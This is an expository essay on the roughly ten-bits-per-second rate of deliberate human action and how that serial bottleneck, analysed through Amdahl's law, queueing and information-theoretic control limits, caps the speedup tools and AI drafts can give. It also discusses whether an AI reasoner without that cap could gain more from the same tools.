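# Human processing speed as a limit on what tools can add

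## What a bit of behaviour is and how a slow step limits a fast tool

Human processing speed is the rate at which a person turns information into deliberate action, meaning action that comes from thought the person attends to and could report, unlike the automatic control of balance or breathing. Psychologists have measured it since the 1950s, in tasks from pressing buttons to memorising packs of cards. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) puts it at about ten bits per second, which is very slow by machine standards. People have still multiplied their abilities with writing, computers and organisations, though their brains have stayed much the same. This raises the questions of how much tools can add when the user's own speed does not change, and whether an artificial intelligence without the same limit would gain more from them.

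An analyst with the activity log of a small social network might want to know how many posts and likes the average user makes. She types a line of code, and the computer returns a number in a few milliseconds. She reads it, thinks it looks too high, and scrolls through the log until she finds a batch of garbled entries. She decides whether to repair them or throw them out, then types the next line. All this takes four minutes, and the computer is working for almost none of that time.

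Measurements of real sessions look similar. In *Observing Fine-Grained Changes in Jupyter Notebooks During Development Time* (2025), Titov, Grotov and colleagues logged more than 100 hours of work by 20 students and professionals in computational notebooks, documents in which a programmer writes a few lines of code, runs them and sees the result underneath. Running the code took 8.96% of the time on average, and only 2.94% for professionals doing data analysis. The sample is small, and the rest of the time includes typing and looking things up as well as thinking.

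In the winter of 1964–65 Scherr (1965), in *An Analysis of Time-Shared Computer Systems*, monitored about 80,000 commands on an early shared computer at MIT. Users took an average of 35.2 seconds for their part of each exchange (median 11), and the processor took 0.88 seconds for its part (median under 0.05). Scherr called the users' part "think time", although it also included typing and the slow printing of output at the terminal. This time hardly depended on how busy the machine was. On evenings and weekends, when about ten people were logged in instead of nearly 28, the average was 32 seconds.

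### Bits, entropy and throughput

A bit is the information gained on learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. One fair coin toss yields one bit. Picking out one of four equally likely possibilities takes two bits, and one of eight takes three. Where some possibilities are likelier than others the average is lower, because an outcome that everyone expected tells an observer little. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, measures that average as entropy:

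H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible outcome, and the sum runs over all of them.

Suppose a panel has eight buttons, each with a lamp above it. The lamps light up at random, all equally often, and a person presses the button under the lit lamp twice a second without error. Each button has a probability of 1/8, and log₂ of 1/8 is −3, so each of the eight terms adds 3/8 of a bit and H is 3 bits per press, or 6 bits per second. If one lamp lit up half the time and the other seven shared the rest equally, a person pressing at the same pace would produce only 2.4 bits per press.

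By entropy alone, though, a cat jumping about on the panel could score as well as the person. Its presses might be just as varied, and they would have nothing to do with the lamps. Zheng and Meister therefore define throughput as mutual information:

I = H(A) − H(A|C)

A is the action and C is the context, meaning the task and everything that has happened so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty an observer who knows the context still has about the action. It is zero for the person who never misses, because the lit lamp determines which button they press, so all 3 bits count. It is 3 bits for the cat, so none count. If someone presses the right button nine times in ten and otherwise presses one of the other seven at random, about 0.75 bits of uncertainty remain. That person's throughput is 2.25 bits per press, or 4.5 per second, so an error rate of one in ten reduces throughput by a quarter.

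The task also determines which actions count as different. Measuring finger movements more finely would keep revealing more entropy, with no natural place to stop, so Zheng and Meister count only the differences that matter for the task. Pressing two different keys counts as two actions, but pressing a key after 91 milliseconds instead of 92 counts as the same action with some noise. This lets them compare people, neurons and machines in one unit, but each figure depends on the task and leaves out anything else the person does, such as humming while pressing buttons.

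Throughput leaves out most of what the senses take in. Zheng and Meister estimate that the 6 million cones in one eye, the receptor cells for colour and detail, can pass on about 1.6 gigabits per second, and that the optic nerve carries 100 megabits per second or less of that onward. The button-presser sees the wall, the ceiling and the whole panel, but the task uses only three bits of this per press. Any limit people bring to their tools arises in choosing what to do, which happens much later in processing than seeing.

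### Rate, delay and one thing at a time

A rate doesn't measure delay. If the person at the panel always presses for the lamp that lit up a second ago, the throughput is still 6 bits per second, but every response comes a second late. That delay is harmless in a game but dangerous when driving.

A tool can improve the rate and make the delay worse. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team whose tasks arrive at random, with an AI drafting some of the answers and people checking them. When most drafts need a quick look but a few need long repairs, the average human time per task can fall while the average wait grows. Suppose tasks reach a single reviewer at random, one every 12.5 minutes on average. If each takes exactly 10 minutes by hand, standard queueing theory gives an average wait of 20 minutes before the reviewer starts on it. If AI cuts nine tasks in ten to 4 minutes but the tenth takes 50,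 the average time per task falls to 8.6 minutes, while the average wait rises to 34 minutes because everything that arrives during a 50-minute repair has to wait.

Work is parallel when several parts of it can go on at once, and serial when each part has to wait for the one before it or for the same worker. Ten people at ten panels together produce 60 bits per second, though no single press comes any sooner. The retina is parallel, with a million outputs each covering its own patch of the image. Deliberate thought looks serial. A person given two tasks at once is late with the second, and chess grandmasters, as Zheng and Meister point out, consider candidate moves one at a time. Such a step is a serial bottleneck, and adding helpers before and after it cannot make the whole process faster than that step.

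### Amdahl's law

The arithmetic for such a step comes from computer design. Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, answered engineers who expected the next big gains to come from joining many processors together. He objected that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were housekeeping, which moved data about in an order that nobody could parallelise. A dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. Throughput could therefore rise no more than five to seven times, however fast the rest became.

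Amdahl's paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name follows in two steps. Let a task take one unit of time, and let a tool speed up share p of it k times. That share now takes p/k, the remainder still takes 1 − p, and the speedup S is the old time divided by the new:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

As k grows, p/k approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). In a ten-hour job where a person spends two hours reading and deciding and a machine spends eight hours on the rest, p is 0.8.

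| Machine's part runs faster by | Time for the job | Whole job faster by | Person's share of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 h | 1.7 times | 33% |
| 10 times | 2 h 48 min | 3.6 times | 71% |
| 100 times | 2 h 5 min | 4.8 times | 96% |
| 1,000 times | 2 h and half a minute | 4.98 times | 99.6% |

No tool can make the job more than five times faster while those two hours of reading remain. Once the machine's part runs ten times faster, another tenfold improvement saves 43 minutes, less than the hour saved by halving the reading time. By the same calculation, a computer that ran every notebook cell instantly would have made the programmers whom Titov and colleagues observed only about 10% faster.

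*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that OpenAI built from the work of 44 occupations, found that GPT-5 completed office tasks about 90 times as fast as experts, who took 404 minutes on average. But an expert then has to review the draft, which took 109 minutes. The calculation also assumes that the expert redoes the job by hand whenever the draft does not beat expert work, and GPT-5's drafts beat it only 39% of the time. With review and rework included, using GPT-5 makes the job 1.12 times as fast, or 1.39 times if the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one passes. The older GPT-4o was 327 times as fast as the experts, but using it made the job slower because so much of its work needed redoing.

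Better drafts raise those figures, but Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that even perfect drafts delivered instantly would leave the 109 minutes of review, which caps the speedup at 404/109, or about 3.7. This cap is probably somewhat too low, since the 109 minutes come from graders seeing each task for the first time, and a practised reviewer would be quicker.

People can read less. Lijo models when that makes sense by having the reviewer weigh time spent checking against time lost to errors that slip through. If an error takes 5 minutes on average to find, 10 to repair and 600 to clean up once it has escaped, checking is worthwhile as long as more than about 0.85% of drafts contain one. Above that threshold, each tenfold fall in the error rate cuts the time worth spending on checking by about 11.5 minutes. The human share therefore shrinks slowly as the tool improves, until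 checking is no longer worthwhile. People may also stop too early. Lijo cites an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen to lie just beyond what GPT-4 did well. With the model and a short introduction to using it, they finished in 26.2 minutes instead of 37.7, but the proportion of right answers fell from 84.5% to 60%.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, challenged a different assumption, that the task stays the same size. At Sandia National Laboratories, three physics programs with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8% had run more than 1,000 times faster on 1,024 processors, where Amdahl's formula allows between 110 and 200. The physicists had used the bigger machine to run bigger simulations, and the serial part, mostly loading and start-up, did not grow with them. In the ten-hour job, the equivalent is to keep the two hours of reading and fill the other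 eight with work on a machine that is a hundred times faster. The day then yields what used to take 802 hours, about eighty times as much, and the gain has no apparent limit as the machine gets faster.

That rescues the human case only if two hours of reading are still enough when the output has grown a hundredfold. They may be for a simulation that ends in one chart, but not for a hundred times as many contracts that each need somebody's judgement. Liang (2026) models the pessimistic answer in *The Novelty Bottleneck*. In this model, a fixed share of the decisions in any task is new to the AI. A person has to settle those and inspect the output, so human effort grows in proportion to the task however capable the AI becomes. A better AI lowers only the effort per decision, from 0.84 to 0.36 units in Liang's simulations.

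Liang acknowledges that the simulations assume this proportionality, so they are not evidence for it. Automatic checks such as software tests would remove some of the human effort, and an AI that learned while it worked could break the proportionality. Liang also excludes AI that pursues its own goals without needing a person to specify them.

### The argument in four steps

In that excluded case, the calculation need not include anyone's reading speed. The core reasoner is whatever sets the goals, chooses the tools and judges the results, whether that is a person's brain or an AI's model. Tool amplification is how much more a person or an AI can achieve by adding tools without changing the core reasoner.

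1. People gained their power largely through tools, from writing to computers and organisations, while their core reasoner, the brain, stayed much the same.
2. The brain makes deliberate choices at a low rate and one at a time. Tools need someone to direct them and judge what they produce, so this rate capped what people could gain from them.
3. An AI's core reasoner need not have that cap.
4. An AI could therefore gain more from the same tools than people have.

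Premise 2 makes two claims, one about psychology and one about work. In Amdahl's formula, the first is about how fast a person gets through the share 1 − p, and the second is about how large that share is. The brain could be as slow as Zheng and Meister estimate and still not have held people back much, if the steps that need it take up a small share of the job or do not grow as the job grows.

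## The estimate of ten bits per second

The psychological half of premise 2, that people make deliberate choices slowly, rests largely on measurements taken for other purposes. In a review published in *Neuron* in December 2024, Zheng and Meister, biologists at the California Institute of Technology, collected existing results from typing, puzzle contests, memory sports, video games and seventy years of laboratory work, and converted each into bits per second. Nine of their twelve rates fall between about 5 and 18 bits per second.

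### Four calculations

A fast typist copying a handwritten page manages 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word means ten keystrokes a second. If all 26 letters were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 4.7 bits and the typist would produce 47 bits per second. English is far more predictable than that, and anyone who has read "bits per seco" knows what comes next. Shannon estimated in 1951 that a character of English carries only about 1 bit for a reader who knows the text before it, so the typist's rate is:

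2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s

Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second. That is about ten bits, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024.

Expert typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters, although their fingers have no further to travel, which suggests that finger speed alone doesn't explain the figure. Zheng and Meister take this as a sign that typists depend on the predictability of English. Practice could also explain the slowdown, since a typist has typed "the" many thousands of times and "xqj" hardly ever.

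The Rubik's cube gives a cleaner test because it separates looking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled cube, then puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. One recent world record was 12.78 seconds, including about 5.5 seconds of inspection. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so the competitor took in about 65 bits during inspection, or 11.8 bits per second. Turning the cube took the remaining 7.3 seconds, a rate of 8.9 bits per second. Blindfold solvers tend to split their time about equally between looking and turning, which suggests that the hands are not the main limit, since turning would then take much longer.

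Memorising could still be the slow part, since the solver has to remember the arrangement until the cube is done. Zheng and Meister therefore look at contests in which people must remember material for longer. In Speed Cards, contestants inspect a shuffled pack of 52 cards and start to recall the order five minutes after they first saw it. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, and the 2018 record-holder inspected it for 12.74 seconds, which gives 17.7 bits per second. Remembering the material for five minutes instead of ten seconds evidently did not lower the rate.

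In another event, 5 Minute Binary, contestants study pages of random ones and zeros for five minutes and then have fifteen minutes to write them down. The record is 1,467 digits. At one bit per digit over 300 seconds, that is 4.9 bits per second.

Zheng and Meister count the card and digit records as within a factor of two of ten bits per second, though the two differ by a factor of 3.6. Both rates also cover only study time. If the binary champion used all fifteen minutes allowed for writing down the digits, the rate for studying and writing combined was 1.2 bits per second.

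### The full range

The twelve figures span a factor of ten, and the method of counting bits changes from row to row.

| Activity | Bits per second | What supplies the bits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 | Digits recalled |
| Pressing the key for a lit lamp | about 5 | Choices among equally likely lamps |
| Tetris, top rank | about 7 | Possible placements of a piece |
| Typing English | 10 | Characters at 1 bit each |
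| StarCraft, professional | 10 | Key presses at 1 bit each |
| Fast arm movements in the laboratory | 10–12 | Distance to a target relative to its width |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube | 11.8 | Possible arrangements |
| Listening to English | about 13 | Characters at 1 bit each |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 | Possible orders |
| Reading English | 28–45 | Characters at 1 bit each |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 | Syllables, with much redundancy left in |
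| Recognising objects | 30–50 | Names from a list of 1,000 nouns |

The estimates for reading, speech and object recognition are well above ten bits per second. The reading estimate is based on eye movements. The eye rests on one spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters, or 28 to 45 letters a second. This estimate includes every letter as information the reader has taken in, whereas the estimates from memory contests include only what people could reproduce.

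The figure for objects comes from a 1956 experiment in which 50 people saw 16 line drawings at once for half a second. Most could name two, and only one person ever named three. A choice among 1,000 common nouns carries about 10 bits, so two names carry about 20. Dividing that by the half second the drawings were visible gives 40 bits per second. This is probably too high for the whole act of seeing and naming, because viewers could keep working out what they had seen after the drawings disappeared.

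The two video-game figures are less reliable than the table suggests. For Tetris, Zheng and Meister allow a piece up to 4 orientations and 9 positions, or 36 placements, and top players place three to four pieces a second. Since log₂ of 36 is 5.2, those inputs give 16 to 21 bits per second, not 7. For StarCraft, a strategy game, they count 1 bit for each of a champion's 1,000 key presses a minute. The result is 16.7 bits per second in their appendix but 10 in their table. The corrected figures would still be close to the card record.

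Most of these people are experts or record-holders, so ten bits per second is closer to a ceiling than to an average. The typing speed comes from a large study of online typing, in which the average participant typed about 52 words a minute, or a little over 4 bits per second by the same calculation. Zheng and Meister consider many of their estimates reliable to within a factor of two.

### Seventy years of earlier measurements

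Psychologists began counting bits soon after Shannon had defined them. In 1952 William Hick had people respond to between two and ten lamps that lit up in random order, and found that reaction time rose with the logarithm of the number of lamps. Ray Hyman repeated the experiment in 1953 with the choices expressed in bits, and his results fell on a straight line:

RT = a + bH

RT is the reaction time and H is the entropy of the choice. The constant a is the time it takes to see and press, regardless of the choice, and b is the extra time per bit. At the 5 bits per second that Hick's work suggested, b is 200 milliseconds, so going from four lamps to eight adds 200 milliseconds to each response.

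Paul Fitts extended the idea to movement in 1954. He had people move a forearm back and forth between two target areas as fast as they could, and defined the difficulty of a movement as log₂(2A/W), where A is the distance between the targets and W is their width. Targets 16 centimetres apart and 2 centimetres wide have a difficulty of 4 bits. Practised subjects reached 10 to 12 bits per second in all four of Fitts's tasks, so a 4-bit movement would take them about 0.4 seconds. Fitts's bits measure precision, by analogy with a signal in a noisy channel, rather than a choice among options, so the agreement with Hick and Hyman is looser than the shared unit makes it seem.

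A figure of about 40 bits per second for consciousness also circulated for decades. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, trace it to a table by the physiologist Manfred Zimmermann, which the science writer Tor Nørretranders popularized. In the 1980s, Zimmermann estimated vision at 10 million bits per second, touch at 1 million, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, taste at 1,000, and conscious processing at no more than about 40.

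In 2019, Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech conveys about 39 bits per second. They recorded speakers of 17 languages and multiplied the information in each syllable by the number of syllables per second. The rate was similar across the languages because speakers of languages with more information per syllable produce fewer syllables per second.

The lowest estimate is for cognitive control, the selection and coordination of thoughts and actions when a person is uncertain what to do. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* (Wu, Dufford and colleagues, 2016) puts its capacity at 3.45 bits per second. Thirty adults saw one, three or five arrows, each pointing left or right, for between a quarter of a second and two seconds before the arrows were covered. They pressed a button for the direction in which most arrows pointed. When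 all the arrows agreed, at least 95% of the answers were right. When five arrows were split three to two, 56% were right after a quarter of a second of viewing and 75% after two seconds.

To turn these scores into a capacity, Wu and colleagues assumed that people look at random groups of three arrows until they find a group that all point the same way. With a three-to-two split, only one group in ten agrees, so a person scans 30 arrows on average. They then found the scanning speed that best reproduces the scores, about 11 arrows a second, and reported its base-2 logarithm, 3.45, as the capacity. Doubling the scanning speed would therefore add only 1 to the capacity, whereas a typist who typed twice as fast would double their bits per second. Individual capacities ranged from 1.00 to 4.55, which corresponds to speeds of 2 to 23 arrows a second.

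The 3 to 4 bits of cognitive control are therefore not on the same scale as the typist's 10, but the measure does seem to capture something that matters for thinking. In *Testing a Cognitive Control Model of Human Intelligence*, Chen, Spagna and colleagues (2019) gave 88 students a version of the arrow task and a second attention test. Cognitive control, as the two tests measured it, overlapped heavily with working memory, the ability to hold and manipulate a few items in mind at once, and was strongly associated with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

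### A billion bits in, ten bits out

Zheng and Meister compare the ten bits per second with an input of about a billion bits per second. They start with a single cone in the eye, whose voltage can vary over about 100 millivolts and fluctuates at random by about 1 millivolt. The cone can therefore signal roughly 100 distinct levels, and it can change about 20 times a second. The standard formula for the capacity of a noisy channel then gives about 270 bits per second. The total for all the cones in one eye is 1.6 billion bits per second, which they round to 10⁹. Dividing by 10 gives a ratio of 10⁸, which they call the sifting number. They suspect it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science.

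The figure of 10⁹ bits per second is what the cones could transmit if each received an unrelated signal. In ordinary scenes, neighbouring points look much alike, and the retina removes much of that repetition before the signal leaves the eye. Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from guinea pig retinas that, scaled up to a human eye, suggest an output of about 10⁷ bits per second. Dividing that by ten bits per second gives a ratio of a million instead of a hundred million.

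A large ratio of input to output is also normal for anything that makes decisions from images. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, took in pictures of 1.2 million bits and assigned each to one of 1,000 categories, an output of 10 bits. The puzzle is why people make so few such decisions at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the discrepancy would shrink if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel, each at 10 bits per second.

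Some people deny that the output is so low, because they seem to see a whole scene in detail at a glance. Zheng and Meister reply that sharp vision covers only a few degrees around the point of gaze. The rest of the scene feels sharp because a person can look there at any moment and find the detail. A reader can test this by staring at one letter on a page and trying to read the letters on either side.

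Photographic memory would be stronger evidence of a higher rate, but "The Unbearable Slowness of Being" cites only one scientific report of it. In 1970 a single subject apparently memorised a pattern of 10,000 random dots well enough to combine it with a second pattern seen on another day and perceive depth. Each pattern was shown for two minutes, so memorising one would require nearly 100 bits per second. Nobody has published a supporting result since. The artist Stephen Wiltshire, who draws whole cities after a helicopter flight, needs a much lower rate. If he correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles, after a 45-minute flight, he would have taken in about 4 bits per second.

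Experience might also shape the brain without passing through awareness. Researchers raised kittens among vertical stripes, and parts of their visual cortex reorganised to match. Zheng and Meister calculate that the kittens learned only about 2 bits, because they saw lines within a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and log₂(180/40) is about 2. This reasoning works for a general fact about the surroundings, such as which way most lines run. It is less convincing for the many particular things people pick up without trying, such as how a friend walks, which nobody has measured.

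### How the figure depends on the observer

The estimate of 10 bits per second for the typist is based on Shannon's figure of 1 bit per character, which depends on how well people can predict English. Shannon had people guess a text letter by letter. From the number of guesses they needed, he concluded that a character carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits, so the same typist might produce from 6 to 13 bits per second.

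Language models can now do the guessing. A model that predicts text well can compress it by giving likely continuations short codes, and the size of the compressed file shows how many bits each character needed. Grégoire Delétang and colleagues reported in 2023 that DeepMind's language model Chinchilla could compress a gigabyte of English Wikipedia to 8.3% of its original size, or about 0.66 bits per character. Chinchilla's training text included Wikipedia, so the compressed size was probably smaller than it would be for unseen text. If the figure is accurate, the estimate for the typist falls from 10 to 6.6 bits per second, and the estimate for the reader falls from 28–45 to about 19–30.

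An observer who predicts the text better learns less from each keystroke, even though the typist's speed has not changed. An estimate of how hard the typist is working should depend on how well the typist can predict the text, and no typist does this as well as a large language model. Human guesses are therefore the better guide, and Shannon's 1 bit per character remains a reasonable middle value.

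The same dependence explains much of the gap between ten bits per second and the higher figures for language. Zheng and Meister take 160 words a minute as a comfortable listening pace, which gives 13 bits per second at 1 bit per character. Coupé and colleagues get three times as much from speech. Faster talking may explain part of the difference, but their method also leaves in much of the redundancy that a listener following the meaning would use. Zheng and Meister note that Coupé and colleagues acknowledge the true rate is lower.

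### What the figure leaves out

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the case for conscious tasks was close to airtight, but the review omitted the unconscious signals that keep people standing and walking. He and Andrew Pruszynski later discussed unconscious motor control in a published Comment on the estimate. Throughput does not include a typist's balance because balance does not affect which letters appear on the page.

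Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, has estimated how much information the body's movements carry. It takes 14 groups of joints, allows each 10 positions and samples them ten times a second. Each position carries log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, so posture alone comes to about 465 bits per second. This assumes that every joint could be in any position at each sample, but a knee's current position largely determines where it will be a moment later. The measure that Zheng and Meister use would therefore exclude most of the 465 bits.

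Nobody knows how many would remain, because nobody has measured the throughput of a whole moving body. The closest measurement in the review comes from a tethered fly. Zheng and Meister used the fly's turning force as its surroundings rotated to calculate a throughput of 0.62 bits per second, about a hundredth of what a single neuron in the fly's visual system carries about such motion. A fly in free flight probably has a higher throughput, because it controls several movements at once.

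Sauerbrei's objection refutes the claim that all human behaviour runs at ten bits per second. It is weaker when the claim is limited to tool use, because the reflexes that keep an analyst upright do not help her decide what to do with a garbled log.

Deliberate thought is harder to capture, because throughput counts only the outcome. In the arrow task, throughput was lower when participants had to think harder. When the arrows were split three to two and shown for two seconds, participants took about 1.5 seconds to answer and were right three times in four. A left-or-right answer with that accuracy carries about 0.2 bits, so their throughput was 0.13 bits per second. With a single arrow shown for a quarter of a second, the same people reached about 1.4 bits per second.

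Zheng and Meister use the game of Twenty Questions in their one attempt to measure thought without movement. If a guesser routinely wins with 20 yes-or-no questions, the other player must have chosen from about a million things in a few seconds, a rate of 10 bits per second or less. This estimate also measures only the choice and leaves out any thinking that led to it. Ten bits per second is therefore a rate for conscious behaviour, and Zimmermann's estimate of 40 bits per second for consciousness itself can't be used to confirm or refute it.

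Two mathematical psychologists have doubted whether bits are a suitable measure for the human mind. One of them, R. Duncan Luce, argued in 2003 that information theory treats possible messages as interchangeable, while the things people perceive have structure. In an experiment that illustrates this, listeners judged the loudness of a 76-decibel tone 215 times. They were wrong 107 times, but 88 of those errors were only one step of 2 decibels. Shuffling the names of the responses would leave the number of bits unchanged, even though a listener who was regularly wrong by 10 decibels would plainly be hearing something different.

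The loudness data appear in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty* (Laming, 2010), which raises a separate problem with Hick's law. Deriving the law from Shannon's theory requires assuming that a person works like a communication channel at or near full capacity. But Shannon's capacity applies to very long messages, with storage that lets the output lag as far behind the input as necessary, whereas a person at a panel of lamps has to answer each lamp as it comes. People also become less accurate when they have to lag behind. In one experiment that Laming cites, sailors made no errors when they answered each signal at once, but they were right 86% of the time when they had to stay two signals behind and 55% of the time when they had to stay three behind.

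Hick's line also depends on how naturally the signals match the responses. In 1959 J. A. Leonard used a vibration under the finger that had to press as the signal, and reaction time hardly rose between two choices and eight. If people processed a fixed number of bits per second, eight choices should have taken longer than two whatever the signal.

Zheng and Meister's arithmetic does not need the assumption that Laming criticizes, because mutual information assumes nothing about the mechanism behind a person's actions. They also acknowledge that information theory does not solve every problem. Luce's point about structure also matters little for tasks such as typing and cards, where an answer is either right or wrong.

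Ten bits per second can be called a speed limit only if the rate stays roughly constant from task to task. In *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, Lam and Zénon (2021) note that the case for a constant rate was based on simple choices between separate options. They study visuomotor tasks, which are closer to everyday activity, and propose counting only the unpredictable information because, they argue, the brain can encode the predictable part with almost no effort.

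The evidence for a fixed rate is thus weak. There is much better evidence for a ceiling, since no well-supported figure for typists, champions or laboratory volunteers exceeds about 50 bits per second. A ceiling of 50 would matter almost as much to what tools can add as a ceiling of 10.

### Why people are so slow

Neurons are noisy, but Zheng and Meister argue that single neurons perform too well for the brain to need to average over a great many of them to get a reliable answer. A neuron in the cortex fires a few times a second and conveys about 2 bits each time, so it transmits roughly as much information per second as the whole person. In monkeys, a single cortical neuron can tell two images apart as precisely as the entire animal. The brain also doesn't seem to keep many spare copies of its neurons. In the primate retina, only one neuron of each type covers each point, and a small stroke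 in the visual cortex can blank out part of a person's sight.

Psychologists more often blame a central bottleneck, a stage that combines goals, memories and sensory data into one decision at a time. This would fit the delays that occur when people attempt two tasks at once, and the inability of a party guest to follow five speakers at once. Zheng and Meister object that nobody has identified the scarce resource. Simulations suggest that a decision needs few neurons. One realistic model of a simple choice used 2,000, and hundreds of such circuits would fit into a square millimetre of cortex. AlexNet's 650,000 units would occupy a few square millimetres. A fruit fly navigates, courts and fights with fewer than 200,000 neurons, and the human prefrontal cortex, which handles planning, has enough neurons for 5,000 fly brains.

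These comparisons probably understate the difficulty. Each simulated circuit does one job that its designers fixed in advance, while a person can take up almost any task on request.

Evolution may explain why people think about one thing at a time. The first nervous systems probably steered small sea creatures towards food, and an animal can follow only one path at a time. Human thinking may have inherited that design. Consistent with this idea, memory champions typically memorize cards and digits by imagining a walk through familiar streets and leaving an item at each stop. Ten bits per second may also have been fast enough for our ancestors, because the threats and opportunities they faced rarely changed too quickly to follow at that rate. Zheng and Meister find this evolutionary account plausible, but it does not identify what causes the limit in today's brain.

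Zheng and Meister suggest, in what they call a very speculative idea, that the brain uses this capacity for switching between tasks. Making tea involves 45 brief subtasks, and a driver looks between windscreen, mirrors and dashboard every few moments, each time with a different question in mind. The brain might need billions of neurons to route the right information to the right place and then change the routing a fraction of a second later. Laboratory studies would have missed this because they usually train an animal to repeat one simple choice. Zheng and Meister want recordings from animals that move quickly through many different tasks.

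Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that perhaps no amount of neural engineering could get around the limit. The cause of the limit is unknown, so both his suggestion and any promise to remove the limit are still guesses.

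## How much control a few bits per second can give

A programmer who has changed a few lines of a large program types "make". This starts a build tool, which works out which of several thousand files the change affects, recompiles them, links the results and runs the tests. The work can keep the machine busy for an hour. If the programmer was equally likely to type any of eight commands at that point, typing "make" conveyed three bits.

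Three bits are enough because other people had already written the compiler, and somebody on the team had written the file that lists the steps. Jiang (2026) explains everyday behaviour in the same way in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, an essay on brain implants. Someone solving a Rubik's cube chooses only which face to turn next or which learned sequence to use, and trained movements, touch and the cube's mechanism do the rest. A short sentence can likewise convey a lot between people who share a language and an earlier conversation.

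In the notation used for throughput, an order must carry at least H(W|T) bits on average, where W is what the person wants done and T is everything the tool or listener already contains. The same wish may need three bits with a well-prepared tool and millions without one. Throughput limits how fast a person can send those bits, so low throughput matters only when a task needs many bits per second.

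### Acting with and without looking

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, worked out in the 1950s how many different responses a regulator needs. A regulator is anything that holds some quantity steady against disturbances, as a thermostat does with temperature. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives Ashby's law as:

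V(E) ≥ V(D) − V(R) − K

Each V is a variety, the number of different possibilities, measured here in bits. V(D) is the variety of the disturbances, V(R) that of the regulator's responses, and V(E) the variety left in the outcome. K is the variety absorbed by passive buffering, such as insulation that evens out the weather before the thermostat has to act. If a control room may face eight different faults (3 bits) and its operator has only two buttons (1 bit), then without buffering at least 3 − 1 = 2 bits remain, or at least four different outcomes.

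The law applies when the same response to two different disturbances leads to two different results. Engineers often build tools that avoid this condition by making one response work for many disturbances. For example, restarting a computer clears many unrelated faults, so the user doesn't need to know which one occurred.

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, separated what a controller can achieve blind from what it gains by looking. Open-loop control acts without observing the system, and closed-loop control, or feedback, observes it first. They proved that:

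ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X;C)

The left side is the amount of uncertainty about the system that feedback removes. ΔH(open) is the most that the controller can remove without observing the system, and I(X;C) is the mutual information between the system's state X and the controller's state C. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only flip it or leave it. Flipping it without looking removes no uncertainty. If the controller looks first, it gains one bit and can make sure the switch ends up off. If it had a reset button that turned the switch off from either position, it wouldn't need to look.

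One bit of information can sometimes add more than one bit of order, so Touchette and Lloyd's summary, that each bit gathered adds at most one, needs a qualification. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, defines the open-loop term as the best result from any starting uncertainty, which may exceed the best result from the actual one. Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults, and one repair routine clears faults A and B while another clears C and D. Running either routine without knowing the fault leaves 1.5 of the original 2 bits of uncertainty. If one bit tells the operator which pair contains the fault, the operator can choose the right routine and remove all 2 bits. That bit improves the result by 1.5 bits because the right routine clears the fault without the operator knowing which of the two it is.

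### Steering something unstable

Faults and switches stay as they are until somebody acts. A stick balanced on a fingertip does not, because the further it tilts, the faster it falls. Suppose errors in its position double every second. Someone who knows where the tip is to within 1 millimetre will know it only to within 2 millimetres a second later, and needs one more bit to halve the uncertainty again. The data-rate theorem generalises this. If errors grow in proportion to e^(λt), where t is time in seconds and λ is the growth rate, the minimum rate for keeping them within bounds is:

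R = λ / ln 2 bits per second

The minimum rates for a system's unstable parts add up, as *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) explains in its review of the theorem's history. A better controller cannot get below the minimum, because the theorem holds even for one that has a perfect model of the system's behaviour and makes the best use of every bit.

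*Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system* (Kostina, Peres and colleagues, 2018) proved that one bit per step is enough to stabilize a system if its errors grow by a factor of less than two at each step, even when random disturbances are occasionally very large. A system that is stable in this sense can still be far off target. If disturbances never exceed 1 centimetre per step, one bit per step can hold the error within 4 centimetres when errors grow by 50% at each step, but only within 20 centimetres when they grow by 90%.

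For a small mass on top of a light stick of length l, λ is √(g/l), where g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). The minimum rate is therefore √(g/l)/ln 2. Shorter sticks fall faster, so they need a higher rate.

People also react late. Leong and Doyle (2016) showed in *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* that, in the worst case, a person balancing a stick amplifies errors in what they see by a factor of at least e^(λτ), where τ is the delay between seeing and acting, typically about 0.3 seconds.

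| Length of stick | Minimum rate (bits per second) | Minimum worst-case amplification at a delay of 0.3 s |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 3.2 | 1.9 times |
| 1 m | 4.5 | 2.6 times |
| 50 cm | 6.4 | 3.8 times |
| 20 cm | 10.1 | 8.2 times |
| 5 cm | 20.2 | 67 times |

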